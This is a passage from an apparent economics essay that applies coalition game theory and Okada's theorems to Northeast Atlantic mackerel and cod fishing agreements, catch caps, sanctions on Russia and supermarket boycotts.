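With three states, an extra cost of 0.81 per boat is enough, about a tenth of what a boat costs to run. With six states it takes 2.33, and with eleven, 3.29. The remaining members gain from imposing the cost because the outsider then sends fewer boats. In the three-state case, the two that remain earn 18.2 together instead of 16. The threat is therefore credible as long as carrying it out costs them nothing.

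In practice it may hurt them, because ports lose business and an angry neighbour can retaliate elsewhere. Norway voted for the cap, but the Commission does not list it among the parties applying the cap in their own waters. Norway may have been protecting the cod agreement. Russia objected to the measures, and the Commission called them insufficient. In the past, Russian boats took around 90% of their mackerel in NEAFC's waters, so the cap covers the right area, but it will only help if someone can enforce it.

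Fishing was also probably not the only motive for these measures. At the same time, the EU was restricting Russian fish imports as part of its 21st package of sanctions. The Commission blames years of overfishing on Russia in particular, but Russia took 9.4% of the mackerel catch in 2024, less than Norway, the UK, the EU or Iceland.

Buyers have put pressure on all the fishing states. Northeast Atlantic mackerel lost its sustainability certification because of overfishing and the poor state of the stock, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*. In October 2026, European supermarkets called for a long-term solution for mackerel and herring, according to Sturgeon (2026), *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*.

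In the 12 − E model, a boycott that lowers every boat's earnings equally, whatever the states agree, does not make an agreement more stable. All profits shrink by the same proportion, so leaving is profitable in exactly the same cases as before. A boycott that ends only when every state has joined can stabilise the agreement, because a state that leaves brings the boycott back. The loss per boat must then be twice the penalty that would be needed if it fell only on the outsider, or 1.61 with three states and 4.65 with six. To have this effect, supermarkets would have to tie their orders to a full agreement, not just to a better fish stock.

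Whether an agreement held together this way is voluntary depends on the measure. A state that closes its own ports uses a right it already had, like a shop that refuses a customer. The cap on high-seas catches binds Russia without its consent, so the cap is voluntary only in the broadest sense.

### Where the theorems fit

The theorems about outsiders get the broad pattern right, since two states agree about cod and six coastal states cannot agree about mackerel. They are less accurate about agreements among only some of the states. In the 12 − E model with seven identical states, four that signed an agreement would each earn 1.44, less than the 2.25 they would earn if nobody cooperated. Yet three or four of the mackerel states have repeatedly signed agreements and continued to fish under them.

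Several of the model's assumptions fail here. The states are unequal, and they compensate one another with quota and access. In the model, an outsider can also send any number of boats to any part of the stock, whereas the EU's boats need permission to follow mackerel into British or Norwegian waters, which limits how much of the members' restraint an outsider can undo. The members may also be restraining themselves very little. States have less reason to leave a coalition that mostly divides up the catch, under a limit well above the scientific advice, than one that holds the fleet to the efficient size.

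The proofs about private information seem to explain less. In the blue whiting talks, the states analysed all the relevant data together and still could not agree, because they disagreed about which data should count. Some wanted to base shares on how many fish are in each zone and for how long, others on past catches there, and some also wanted to consider how much a country depends on fishing. Each state could argue for the measure that favoured it without hiding any information.

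Shares based on past catches also reward states for overfishing while they negotiate. This is a problem for Okada's argument about renegotiation, because a state that holds out for ten years may return with a larger fleet and a longer catch record to support its claim. Okada's stronger theorem also assumes that members never leave, but the Faroes did.
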